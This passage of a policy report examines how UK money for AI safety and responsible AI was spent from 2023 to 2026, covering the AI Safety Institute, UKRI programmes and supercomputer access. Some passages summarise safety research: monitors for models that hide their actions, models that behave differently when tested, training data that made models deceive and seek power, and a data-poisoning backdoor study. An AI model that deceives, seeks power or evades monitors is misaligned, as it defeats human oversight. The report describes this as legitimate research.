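Ministers had good reasons to keep some of the work in Whitehall. In her November 2023 letter to the Lords committee, Donelan argued that only governments could run national security tests, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge and the work could create legal problems for private organisations. For example, someone has to know how to make a nerve agent to judge whether a chatbot's advice on making one would work. Most universities would not want to store that information or give students access to it.

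AI companies were also more likely to share unreleased models with one government body than with dozens of university departments. Nine companies agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing models before and after release, and by February 2024 the Institute had begun testing unreleased models. Ministers and officials argued that without such access, nobody outside the companies could verify the companies' results.

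Hiring directly was also faster than funding universities. In his first 11 weeks, Hogarth assembled a team of researchers with a combined 50 years of experience in frontier AI. The first university grants took about nine months from announcement to award, although a general election and a change of government came in between. A minister who wanted results for the Bletchley summit could not have waited that long.

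These arguments are stronger for secret or urgent work than for basic research, which was one of the Institute's three functions and which academics could do without classified information. They also don't fully explain the contracts. The Institute was willing to pay a non-profit in California for biology tests and later to buy tests of dangerous capabilities from outside suppliers, so some of this work could be done outside government. DSIT may have been right that only FutureHouse could do the biology tests, but it could have paid British universities to develop the same skills for future work.

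The Institute produced some things that academics could use for free. In May 2024 it released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, as open source, so university groups could run standard tests without writing their own systems. Universities also gained from having more people in government who understood their work and could argue for funding it.

However, the Institute was also competing with universities for scarce staff. Hogarth described frontier AI researchers as "some of the hardest people to hire in the world". Oxford and Cambridge had already lost many specialists to companies that paid far more, and the Taskforce then took up the time of several who had stayed. DSIT had also recruited Rajkumar partway through a PhD. In its 2023–24 report, DSIT listed the weakness of university funding among its own principal risks.

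The names the Institute published suggest that the loss to universities was small. Only five of the people mentioned here came from British universities, and most of them kept their posts or had a route back. Many of the other senior recruits came from companies. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director, and Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. In those cases the government brought expertise into the public sector that universities would have struggled to afford.

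The larger loss to universities was the funding they might otherwise have received. At UKRI's average of £0.5 million per grant, the Institute's £65 million a year would pay for 130 new university projects annually. Those projects could not have tested unreleased models for weapons risks, but even a tenth of the money would have paid for 13 grants a year, each more than twice the size of those the Institute offered in its first round.

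### How much can be traced to universities?

The table estimates how much of the £100 million went to UK universities. The low figures count only payments that public records show reaching a university by 31 March 2025. The high figures show how much universities would have received if every uncertainty were resolved in their favour.

| Route | Low | High | Assumptions behind the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
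| First round of open grants | £0 | £3.4 million | All 17 university-led projects received £200,000, kept all of it, and drew it from the original £100 million |
| Evaluation fund | £0 | £2.3 million | The full value of the contract went to UK universities |
| Academics on loan | £0 | £0.6 million | The government repaid universities £150,000 a year for about four years of work in total |
| Faculty and FutureHouse contracts | £0 | £0 | Neither organisation paid a UK university to do part of the work |
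| Total | £0 | £6.3 million | |

The traceable share is therefore between zero and about 6%. The actual share is probably above zero, because universities won grants during the original funding period. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* confirms an award to Oxford, for example. The share is probably below 6%, because Smarter Society must have kept some of its contract to cover its own costs and other organisations could also supply evaluations.

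The universities' share is about 3% if grants are counted when the Institute awards them, but less than 1% if the money is counted when universities spend it, because most of the work took place after March 2025. Both figures exclude the evaluation fund and the seconded academics, for which there are no published payments to universities. They also exclude any university contract that does not mention the Taskforce or the Institute, and the publicly funded supercomputers, which had a separate budget.

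## What did UKRI fund as "responsible and trustworthy AI" in 2023 and 2024?

On 14 June 2023, two days after Sunak first described the Taskforce's £100 million as safety funding, Chloe Smith announced £54 million for "trustworthy and secure" AI. UKRI gave nearly all of this money to universities. Over the following year it also expanded an arts and humanities programme on responsible AI and set up nine AI research hubs. Universities got far more from these schemes than from the Taskforce, but mostly for research on how hospitals, police forces, schools and companies use AI. Little of the money was spent on looking for dangerous behaviour in the most capable models.

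### What the £54 million paid for

UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* divides the total into four parts:

- £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a consortium under the University of Southampton.
- £13 million for projects that use AI to help the UK reach net zero emissions.
- £8 million for two Turing AI fellowships, both at Oxford.
- £2 million for 42 feasibility studies in businesses, on tools that check AI systems for fairness, safety, privacy and similar qualities.

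The consortium and the business studies made up £33 million, or 61% of the package. The rest was less closely connected to trustworthiness. Of the two Turing fellows, Alison Noble planned to include AI ethics in medical imaging research, and Michael Bronstein worked on mathematics that could help design drugs and foods. The UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* (2023) lists 13 net zero grants totalling £13.5 million. They cover only seven subjects because several universities shared a project. Leicester received the largest grant, £2.5 million for computer models of land that learn from new data, and Exeter received £1.7 million to help plan new woodland.

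Ministers presented the package in two ways on the same day. In UKRI's notice, Smith called safe and responsible AI one of the government's top priorities and said the money complemented the Taskforce and the coming summit. The government's press release was mainly about growth and better-paid jobs. Neither aim explains the largest award, because Responsible AI UK had started on 1 May, a week after ministers announced the Taskforce. UKRI must have chosen it while the government was still presenting AI mainly as a way to raise productivity.

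### The earlier work on robots and driverless cars

Responsible AI UK grew out of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS), a £33 million UKRI programme that began in 2020. Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars and drones, take in information about their surroundings, learn from it and act with little or no human control. The University of Southampton ran the programme's central hub with King's College London and the University of Nottingham. Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) put the hub's share of the funding at £12 million.

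UKRI also paid for six smaller centres, or "nodes", each studying one property such a system needs. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists functionality at Bristol, governance and regulation at Edinburgh, resilience at York, trust at Heriot-Watt, verifiability at Leicester and security at Lancaster. Verifiability means being able to prove that a system will keep to its rules, for example that a drone will stay out of the airspace around an airport. This is harder to prove for chatbots, because nobody can write down in advance everything they should and shouldn't say.

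Many of the same people moved to the new consortium. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, directed the TAS hub and became the consortium's chief executive, and Joel Fischer of Nottingham led research at both. RAi UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024) describes several projects that the hub funded in April 2023 to lead into the new programme. In one, researchers built a robot that nodded and blinked while people talked to it, and tested whether this made them trust it too much. In another, they asked whether people would act on legal advice from a large language model. The technology was changing from robots to chatbots, but the researchers still mainly studied the people using it.

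### How Responsible AI UK passes on its money

The consortium, which calls itself RAi UK, both does research and funds it. UKRI made one large award to Southampton and its partners, who then ran their own competitions to regrant money to other universities. Ramchurn's deputy is Gina Neff of Cambridge, and the other senior posts went to professors at Swansea, Nottingham, Glasgow, King's and Southampton.

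The team chose its subjects after open meetings in London, Belfast, Cardiff and Glasgow and 22 smaller roundtables. It settled on three themes: AI in organisations and the economy, the harms and benefits of AI, and law and regulation. It then gave out money through five schemes:

- Impact Accelerator: seven projects, from December 2023, to put existing research into practice.
- International Partnerships: 11 projects with institutions abroad, from February 2024.
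- Keystone: three large projects, from May 2024.
- Satellite: two projects on productivity and public opinion, with extra money from UKRI.
- Skills: six projects, from September 2024, to produce teaching materials.

The first four schemes supported 23 projects at 28 universities. RAi UK received more than 370 applications, so about 6% succeeded, a similar success rate to that of the AI Safety Institute's first grants.

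UKRI first gave the RAi UK consortium £31 million for four years and later added £4 million, which explains the £35 million total that RAi UK reports. RAi UK distributed £14.6 million in its first year and more than £17 million, about half of the total, by the end of 2024. The other half presumably covered later calls and the consortium's own researchers, staff and events. Some of it went to King's College London, whose *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023) reports that the university received £5 million of the original £31 million.

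Regranting was quick. RAi UK opened its first call in July 2023, two months after it started. The winners began work five months later, compared with about nine months for the Institute's first grants. But regranting gives the consortium's leaders a large say in what other universities can study, and the money can pass through several organisations. For example, Public Voices in AI, the satellite project on public opinion, received £750,000 and set aside up to £195,000 of it for four community projects, including one with the Migrants' Rights Network.

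### The three keystone projects

RAi UK spent the most on its keystone projects. Applicants had to form a consortium, start by 1 May 2024 and finish within 48 months, according to UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*. The call opened only five months before that date, which favoured researchers who already had partners. Each of the three winners received about £3.5 million, 17 times the largest grant in the Institute's first round, and had four years to spend it instead of one.

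Marion Oswald of Northumbria University leads PROBabLE Futures, a project on AI in policing and the courts. Many police AI tools produce probabilities. Facial recognition software, for instance, might report a likely match, which an officer treats as a lead and a prosecutor later presents as an identification, so the jury may not learn that the match was uncertain. Oswald's team follows such results from the police through prosecution, trial, sentencing and probation to see where the uncertainty is lost.

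AdSoLve, led by Maria Liakata at Queen Mary University of London, studies large language models in medicine and law. The team works with doctors, lawyers and patients to decide what a model has to get right, and builds a benchmark from those requirements. It then tries to fix the weaknesses it finds, such as poor reasoning about the order of events in a patient's history.

Simone Stumpf's project at Glasgow, PHAWM, aims to let patients, teachers and other people without technical training audit AI systems, work that AI specialists usually do. Her team is building software and instructions for them, and testing these on search engines, museum collections, AI-assisted Wikipedia articles and tools that predict which patients will return to hospital.

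UKRI announced these awards in May 2024, together with the two satellite projects, in *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. Of the £12 million, £10.5 million was for the keystones. UKRI had allocated that money when the consortium began, so the June 2023 headline figure already included it.

### BRAID: responsible AI in the arts and humanities

The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), another part of UKRI, started Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor run it at the University of Edinburgh with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* defines responsible AI as developing and using AI in ways that "address ethical concerns and minimise the risk of negative consequences". That definition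 could cover almost any harm, but the programme's purpose is to bring arts, humanities and social science researchers into the field.

AHRC planned to spend £15.9 million on BRAID by 2028. In February 2024 it began ten scoping projects, which lasted six months and cost £2.2 million in total. One, also led by Oswald, looked at West Midlands Police's data ethics committee. Another examined how the Royal Armouries could use AI to describe colonial collections without repeating old prejudices.

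BRAID then awarded fellowships, which cost £2.4 million according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures*. The group announced in May 2024 had 17 fellows, or about £140,000 each, and Edinburgh Innovations said every fellow would work with an outside organisation. By October 2026 BRAID had awarded 25 fellowships, with partners including Microsoft, the BBC and the schools inspectorate Ofsted.

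The largest BRAID grants went to three "demonstrators", which began in January 2025 and shared £3.5 million over three years. UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors* describes them:

- Royal Holloway: AI tools to help musicians find audiences and receive fair payment.
- Nottingham: ways to use AI to preserve and restage complex artworks.
- Bath Spa: how to govern AI's effects on the environment.

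### The nine AI research hubs

EPSRC made a much larger investment in February 2024, when it committed £80 million to nine hubs, an average of almost £9 million each. The University of Bristol's *Bristol scientists supercharge Artificial Intelligence in revolutionary £80 million national initiative* reported that the university's two hubs had received £21 million, more than a quarter of the total. The list below follows UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*.

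| Host | Director | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol | Sidharth Jaggi | Theory of AI spread across many devices |
| Bristol | Seth Bullock | Collective intelligence for healthcare, cities and finance |
| Edinburgh | Sotirios Tsaftaris | Cause and effect in healthcare data |
| Edinburgh | Themis Prodromakis | Design of electronic materials and microchips |
| Lancaster | Paul Fearnhead | Probability and uncertainty in AI |
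| Liverpool and Imperial | Andrew Cooper and Kim Jelfs | Chemical discovery |
| University College London (UCL) | David Barber | Generative models |
| Oxford | Michael Bronstein | Mathematical foundations of AI |
| Newcastle | Rajiv Ranjan | Security of AI that runs close to where data is collected |

EPSRC set up the hubs to advance AI and its uses and did not present them as a responsible AI programme, but the people involved often used the language of safety. In King's College London's *King's part of £80 million boost in AI research* (2024), Hana Chockler described the aim of the Edinburgh healthcare hub as a "robust, safe and trusted AI system" for predicting and preventing disease. A doctor would want such a system to work for patients unlike those in its training data, which is a serious safety requirement but has little to do with whether an AI agent might resist human control.

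The same notice included £9 million for research with the United States on safer, responsible and trustworthy AI and on AI for science. UKRI also put £19 million into developing business tools like those in the feasibility studies. In UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*, Kedar Pandya, a senior official, said this funding would speed up the adoption of responsible AI across the economy. Ministers had first wanted something similar from the Taskforce.

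### What eight of the projects studied

The next table sorts eight projects by what their researchers set out to study, according to the descriptions that UKRI and RAi UK published. It uses four categories:

- Frontier models: testing them for dangerous abilities or behaviour.
- Alignment: making AI systems do what people intend.
- Robustness and assurance: checking that systems in use, or close to it, work reliably, securely and fairly.
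- Law, ethics and public trust: studying rules, rights and attitudes.

Projects that fit two categories are listed under the one that matches their main product. The selection includes the three keystones, the larger satellite and four other projects whose descriptions come close to AI safety research, so it probably overstates the programmes' focus on safety.

| Project | Lead | Public money | Main product | Category |
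|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBabLE Futures | Northumbria | Almost £3.5 million | Framework for AI in policing and courts | Law, ethics and public trust |
| AdSoLve | Queen Mary | About £3.5 million | Tests for language models in medicine and law | Robustness and assurance |
| PHAWM | Glasgow | About £3.5 million | Auditing tools for non-specialists | Robustness and assurance |
| Public Voices in AI | Sheffield | £750,000 | Evidence and guidance on public opinion | Law, ethics and public trust |
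| DOMINOS | York | Share of RAi UK funds | Software that checks whether robots follow rules | Robustness and assurance |
| Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins | Alan Turing Institute | Share of £2.2 million | Platform for developers to address ethical risks | Robustness and assurance |
| Hub on AI near data sources | Newcastle | Share of £80 million | Defences against cyber-attacks and bad data | Robustness and assurance |
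| Hub on generative models | UCL | Share of £80 million | Tools for building generative models | None of the four |

No project falls under frontier models or alignment. DOMINOS comes closest to alignment. Its team checks whether a robot, such as one that helps people at home, will still follow social and legal rules when something unexpected happens. But people wrote those rules for the robot, whereas alignment researchers mostly worry about goals that a model learns in training without anyone writing them down.

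The UCL hub is the hardest to classify. UKRI said the hub's tools would help people build "responsible generative models", and that work could include alignment research. But UKRI did not say what would make the models responsible, and a hub that improves generative models for industry may only make them more capable.

### Does this count as safety research?

Researchers who wanted to work on alignment had reason to be disappointed. The Cambridge group that studies AI agents that conceal their actions would have had to present its work as research for a hospital, a police force or a similar partner. Such partners have little use for a study of models they do not yet have. The group would also have needed collaborators from other disciplines, and probably access to models and computing power that RAi UK could not provide.

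The wording of RAi UK's themes did not rule out such a project, since one of them was how to minimise the harms of AI. The published figures do not show whether alignment researchers applied and were rejected or never applied. Either way, they would have been at a disadvantage, because there were so many applicants for so few awards and TAS had already built a community around law, robots and human behaviour.

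The programmes' leaders saw a gap beyond technical testing. In The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop 'trustworthy' AI*, Ramchurn said that trustworthy AI "tends to be looked at from a very technical perspective", with tests in well-defined settings. Announcing the keystones, he said they addressed the most pressing challenges society faced from rapid advances in AI. Oswald warned that, with AI tools passing results from one part of the justice system to another, "a miscarriage of justice is only a matter of time". In *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* (2026), Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, compared public unease about AI with the British backlash against genetically modified food in the 1990s, and argued that a technology people do not accept may never deliver its benefits.

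Oswald's and Liakata's projects can reasonably be called "safety" research, because AI can already cause serious harms such as wrongful convictions and missed cancers by failing in ordinary use. The label is harder to justify for the projects on live music and restaging artworks, however worthwhile they are.

But their methods would not have solved the alignment researchers' problem. A benchmark like AdSoLve's is useful only if a model behaves the same way in tests as it does with patients, and alignment researchers worry about models that can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. They call this "situational awareness" and usually treat it as a warning sign. AdSoLve's team proposed to give language models more situational awareness, but it probably meant a better grasp of a patient's or client's circumstances.

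UKRI could have funded both kinds of research. One keystone-sized award, about a tenth of RAi UK's budget, would have paid several alignment researchers for four years. None of these programmes reserved money for alignment research.

### What the programmes produced

RAi UK's researchers had reported 157 publications, 103 partnerships and 36 cases of influence on policy by August 2025, according to its second annual report (RAi UK, 2025). They had also reported £1.9 million in further funding. RAi UK estimated the total at £3 million or more, and £3 million is less than 9% of what UKRI provided.

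Some of the influence is easy to identify. Andrew McStay's team at Bangor University completed an international engineering standard for AI that imitates empathy, which was published in 2024. Babak Akhgar's team at Sheffield Hallam University wrote 12 principles for holding the police accountable for their use of AI, and five police forces were reviewing the guidance in 2025. Stumpf's team released the first version of its auditing software by October 2025, after holding workshops on health with 17 people and workshops with 96 heritage professionals. Participants preferred to record "events" rather than "harms" so that they could note good results as well as bad ones.

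AdSoLve's results sound the most impressive but need more explanation. RAi UK reported that three NHS trusts had tried the project's toolkit, with a 15% fall in demographic bias in diagnostic tools and a 20% rise in clinicians' confidence in AI outputs. It did not name the tools or explain how the trusts measured either change. Higher confidence is an improvement only if the tools are reliable, which the project was meant to assess.

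These figures come from the programmes themselves, and there seems to be no published outside evaluation of RAi UK or BRAID. *Shaping responsible innovation through AI* (Chen, Acur and colleagues, 2026), a wider study, comes closest. It examined 3,287 UKRI-funded social science projects related to AI and found growing attention to privacy, fairness, transparency and similar concerns, though this varied a good deal between projects. It proposed that UKRI assess these concerns throughout a project's life. Responsible AI had not become routine in the rest of UKRI-funded research, several years and tens of millions of pounds after UKRI began funding it as a subject.

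### As the money runs down

RAi UK's original four years end in spring 2027, and its later funding calls were much smaller. In October 2025 it offered grants of up to £50,000 for researchers' travel and living costs (RAi UK, 2025). In January 2026, 11 projects shared nearly £200,000, or about £18,000 each. They included a study of AI note-taking in hospitals and one on AI's effect on the gender pay gap. In the announcement, RAi UK (2026) said the projects aligned closely with the Starmer government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

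The consortium's plans for 2026 also followed the government's priorities. It promised to support economic growth, the NHS's adoption of AI and security "at home and abroad", and to break down "barriers to opportunity", a phrase from Labour's 2024 election campaign. It also put more effort into start-ups, with a scheme that aimed to bring 300 researchers into hackathons and produce seven funded businesses. Two of its three enterprise fellows were Lars Kunze, who was developing software to analyse "black box" recordings from autonomous machines and explain their accidents, and David Elizondo, who was using AI to detect damaged bananas.

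Much of the other work will outlast the consortium's first funding period. The keystones can continue until spring 2028, and BRAID, which now includes seven projects with American researchers, runs until May 2029. UKRI's newer funding is for more technical research. *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* offers up to £482,000 per project for speculative research, starting in February 2027, on explaining how AI systems reach their answers. Many alignment researchers study the same question, so the Cambridge group could apply without a hospital or police force as a partner. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reports a larger investment in AI research at those two universities.

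RAi UK's leaders have meanwhile begun to comment on the testing of frontier AI, the Institute's subject. In September 2026 Ramchurn, Neff and Wendy Hall contributed to an article on Anthropic's decision not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the Institute for assessment. The article's title on RAi UK's website described "the end of the road for mutual collaboration" on testing frontier AI. None of the consortium's first 23 projects was about who gets to test such models.

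## What happened to the computing power promised to researchers?

Researchers got two of the three supercomputers that ministers promised in 2023 and are still waiting for the largest. Universities have used Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge free of charge for hundreds of projects. Since 2025, however, the government has steered the largest awards of computing time towards science, start-ups and its own AI bodies, and safety research at universities has no reserved share.

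### What computing time is worth

Most AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). Funders award time on them in GPU hours, each meaning one chip for one hour.

Suppose the Cambridge group wants to know whether a monitor can catch a large model that hides its actions. The researchers need to retrain the model and inspect its internal workings. Companies rarely allow this with their best products, so the researchers download an open model, whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes, so loading it takes at least five chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Training can take eight times as much memory, because the software stores several more numbers for every parameter.

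The group uses 76,800 GPU hours to train ten versions of the model, each on 64 chips for five days. It then uses another 23,000 to test its monitors on eight chips for four months. The total of about 100,000 GPU hours is realistic for Isambard-AI. According to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, a project on financial forecasting used 50,000 GPU hours, one on video of people's daily lives used 180,000, and one on language models for Welsh, Irish and other British languages used more than half a million.

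Commercial rental prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, so Isambard-AI's cost is a steadier basis for an estimate. The University of Bristol says the machine cost £225 million, and *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a government guide, lists 5,448 chips. If every chip ran continuously for five years, each GPU hour would cost about 94p, and the group's experiment would cost £94,000. A company that rents out chips also has to make a profit and pay for idle hours. If it charged twice as much, the experiment would cost £188,000.

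A research group would struggle to cover either sum with an average UKRI grant of £0.5 million. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year including overheads, employing one for three years uses £450,000 and leaves £50,000 for everything else. The group would also have to set its budget before knowing how many training runs would fail.

Free computing time solves that problem but creates another, because the group also needs a separate cash grant to pay its researchers. It may get one without the other. The dates may not match either, because a grant usually lasts several years and an award of computing time lasts three to 12 months.

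### The promises of 2023

In the March 2023 Budget, the government promised about £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and the AI Research Resource (AIRR). An exascale machine performs a billion billion calculations a second and can simulate things like the climate or a new material in great detail. A government review had recommended building one in stages and finishing it by 2026, according to *UK Exascale comes a big step closer* by EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* later named Edinburgh as the preferred site.

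A week after the Budget, the science minister George Freeman told Parliament that the £900 million investment was "subject to business case approval" (Freeman (2023), in *ICT*). The Treasury had not yet agreed to all the spending that ministers had announced.

The AIRR moved faster. Ministers increased its funding around the time of the Bletchley summit, and by August 2024 it had £300 million in place, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. A contract notice, BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, describes the AIRR as a £250 million programme, while the government's guide expects spending on the two machines to pass £350 million by 2030. These totals overlap because they count the same programme, and the highest includes later years.

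Dawn, with 1,024 Intel chips, was much smaller than Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025. The Conservatives had promised another £500 million for the AIRR and put the cost of the Edinburgh machine at £800 million.

### Why Labour shelved £1.3 billion

In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour shelved both the £800 million and the £500 million, the BBC reported in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had just said that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion hole in the public finances. DSIT told Times Higher Education that the government was making difficult decisions because of "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". The AIRR kept its £300 million because that money was already in the budget.

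Edinburgh had already built a £31 million building for the new machine. A week later, Coveney and Highfield (2024) argued in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* that the country needed a long-term plan that did not depend on political whim. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, rejected the criticism in November. According to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), he told MPs that the project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated funds to it, and he was frustrated at having to apologise.

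Kyle was right to distinguish an announcement from a budget, and Freeman's answer supports him. But Freeman had also said that the first investments would start in 2023, and UKRI had chosen a site, so Edinburgh had good reason to start building. Kyle's defence also did little to answer Coveney and Highfield, because a research group can't plan around a machine that ministers may drop, whichever party is to blame.

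### The plans return

The government changed course within a year. In January 2025 it accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan's proposal to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. In June the Spending Review provided up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, compared with the £800 million the government had shelved ten months earlier.

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) put the cost of expanding the AIRR at more than £1 billion. Capacity would rise from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops". These measure the quick, approximate calculations that AI uses, so the figures aren't comparable with the exascale target for Edinburgh. DSIT expected yearly spending to rise gradually and pass £300 million in 2029, so much of the new capacity will probably arrive late in the decade.

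DSIT planned to open the Edinburgh machine in 2027. In autumn 2026, EPCC was still helping to choose a supplier and expected the service to start in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026). The machine will replace ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer, and run scientific simulations as well as AI. Safety researchers will probably keep relying mainly on the AIRR.

Cambridge expanded its part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) in 2026 by adding Zenith, a machine it built with AMD, Dell and Intel, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dawn*. UKRI now offers researchers time on Isambard-AI and Zenith.

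### Who can apply for time?

The Institute has had priority on the AIRR since 2023. The 2025 roadmap turned this into a guaranteed share of computing time, and gave another share to the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body that invests in British AI companies. Each decides how to use its time. DSIT divided the rest between general use and the government's scientific priorities, on the principle of "inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone could apply, but DSIT would favour large projects over spreading the time thinly. The department did not state how much time each group would get, and techUK commented that "more detail is needed".

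The table lists the main routes to computing power for researchers since 2025. Information on the smaller routes comes from the government's guide, and information on the larger ones comes from UKRI, the government's *AI open access call* and the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

| Route | Intended users | GPU hours per project | Time to use them |
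|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in any UK organisation | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Research teams in any UK organisation | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| AI for Science | Projects in priority scientific fields | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Projects in priority scientific fields | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
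| Sovereign AI | Companies in the fund's portfolio | Up to 1 million | – |

Gateway is the only one of these routes that both accepts university groups and has no closing date. It would provide a tenth of the computing power the Cambridge group's experiment needs, enough to check that the software works and perhaps train one version of the model.

The Innovator route would have suited the group best because it offered the right amount of time and covered new algorithms and software tools without tying them to a scientific field. UKRI expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. If they hadn't, it treated the first month as a trial.

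After that route closed, the government moved the route's subjects into the open access call, under a priority area called "AI for scientific discovery". The other priority areas were engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety was not a priority area. The Cambridge group could have described its monitors for deceptive AI agents as new software tools, but they would have been competing with projects on cancer drugs and fusion reactors, and assessors scored each application partly on how well it fitted a priority area.

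The selection method was also unusual. Applicants each reviewed up to five rival proposals, and those who missed the deadline lost their own chance of an award. UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers and chose between strong ones partly at random. University project leaders had to be lecturers or the equivalent, so a postdoctoral researcher needed a senior colleague to lead the application.

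Officials from the business department, BIST, took part in the final decisions alongside UKRI and reserved the right to pause a project if a more urgent one needed the machine. The government therefore has more control over individual awards of computing time than over UKRI's research grants, where the Haldane principle keeps ministers out of such decisions.

### Competition from start-ups

The open access call offered 8 million GPU hours in total. At 94p an hour, that is worth about £7.5 million, a little less than the £8.5 million the Institute announced for its first open grants. The 8 million hours are about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could provide in a year if every chip ran constantly.

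In June 2026, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that start-ups had submitted more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours. The whole of Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million in a year. The government doubled the computing time available to start-ups that Sovereign AI supports.

Some of this time may go to safety-related work, since Sovereign AI's *Strategic Assets* includes "trust & assurance" among the subjects it supports. Members of the Cambridge group could seek up to a million GPU hours for a safety product if they started a company to sell their monitors, but if they stayed at the university they would have to present the same work as a contribution to science.

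### Safety projects on Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol's selection of ten projects from Isambard-AI's first year includes two on AI safety. The Institute was involved in both.

Puria Radmard and colleagues at Geodesic Research worked with the Institute to test whether stories about dangerous AI make models more dangerous. They wrote fake news, research articles and fiction that showed AI behaving well or badly, then trained language models from scratch on different mixtures. Models trained on examples of badly behaved AI were more likely to deceive and seek power, while positive examples had the opposite effect. The positive material had a strong effect even when it made up only 0.1% of the training data. Such experiments need a lot of computing time because researchers must train a new model for every mixture they compare.

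In the other project, Alex Souly of the Institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning. In this kind of attack, someone publishes harmful text online, hoping that a developer will train a model on it and so give the model a hidden weakness, known as a backdoor. The team found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. Researchers had previously assumed that larger models would need proportionally more.

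Both projects produced substantial results on alignment and security, and the data poisoning study shows that academics at the Turing could benefit from the Institute's access. But neither project had a university as its named lead. The University of Bristol does not state the GPU hours for either project or which route provided them.

### How much time has gone to safety?

There appears to be no published figure for the share of AIRR time that has gone to AI safety research or to the Institute. The available totals cover all subjects. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), an article about the government's first evaluation of the AIRR, attributes 414 projects to 43 universities. The University of Bristol counts about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users on Isambard-AI, including companies and public bodies. Two of the ten projects in a publicity article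 from the university are on safety, but the university chose the ten to show a range of subjects, so they can't be used to estimate the proportion.

Under a £265,224 evaluation contract, the government asked the consultancy London Economics to examine whether the AIRR had led to "safer AI" as well as more research, skills and adoption. Salmon reports that around two-fifths of users credited the AIRR with new innovations, products or services, but mentions no result for safety.

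London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand at first, but that demand was nearing the limit as Sovereign AI and others used more time. The University of Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has attracted more requests than it could meet. Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that the university now wants money for a larger successor.

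Even the twentyfold expansion may not be enough. Salmon reports that another consultancy, Technopolis, forecasts that UK demand for AI computing will grow to about 30 times its current level by 2031. If that is right, competition for the AIRR could be stronger in 2030 than it is now.

Groups that miss out can try their universities' own machines, but those have funding problems too. Eight universities in northern England shared a system called Bede until its funding ended in July 2026. Six of them are paying to keep it running for another year, and outside researchers no longer have an allocation, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). Bede's older chips have spare capacity, but demand already exceeds capacity on its newer ones, which are from the same Nvidia family as Isambard-AI's.

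## How much of the growth-focused AI Opportunities Action Plan was for safety?

The twentyfold expansion of the AIRR was one of 50 recommendations in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Starmer's government published in January 2025 to speed up economic growth. Two were mainly about making AI safer, and four more touched on safety or security. In the June 2025 Spending Review, the Treasury set aside about £2 billion for the plan. The Institute was to get £240 million (12%), and the Treasury named no sum for university safety research.

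### From the Taskforce to the plan

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, Labour commissioned Matt Clifford to write its own AI plan. Clifford was still chair of ARIA and had advised Sunak's government on the Taskforce and the Bletchley summit. The plan's purpose was growth from the start. DSIT's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits* cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise UK productivity by up to 1.5% a year.

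Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (DSIT, 2025) recommends that the government first provide foundations such as computing power, data, skills and regulation, then spread the use of AI through public services and businesses, and finally help to create British companies at the frontier. The second and third parts closely resemble the two tasks that stayed in DSIT when the Institute replaced the Taskforce. Those tasks became part of Clifford's plan and received funding five months later.

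Clifford justified the spending as an "asymmetric bet". If progress in AI slowed, Britain would still gain from using existing systems. If progress continued, a country without its own frontier companies would leave the important decisions to others. He therefore thought that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. His comparison did not include the possibility that more powerful AI might cause serious harm, but he argued that national champions would give the UK some influence over the safety of future systems.

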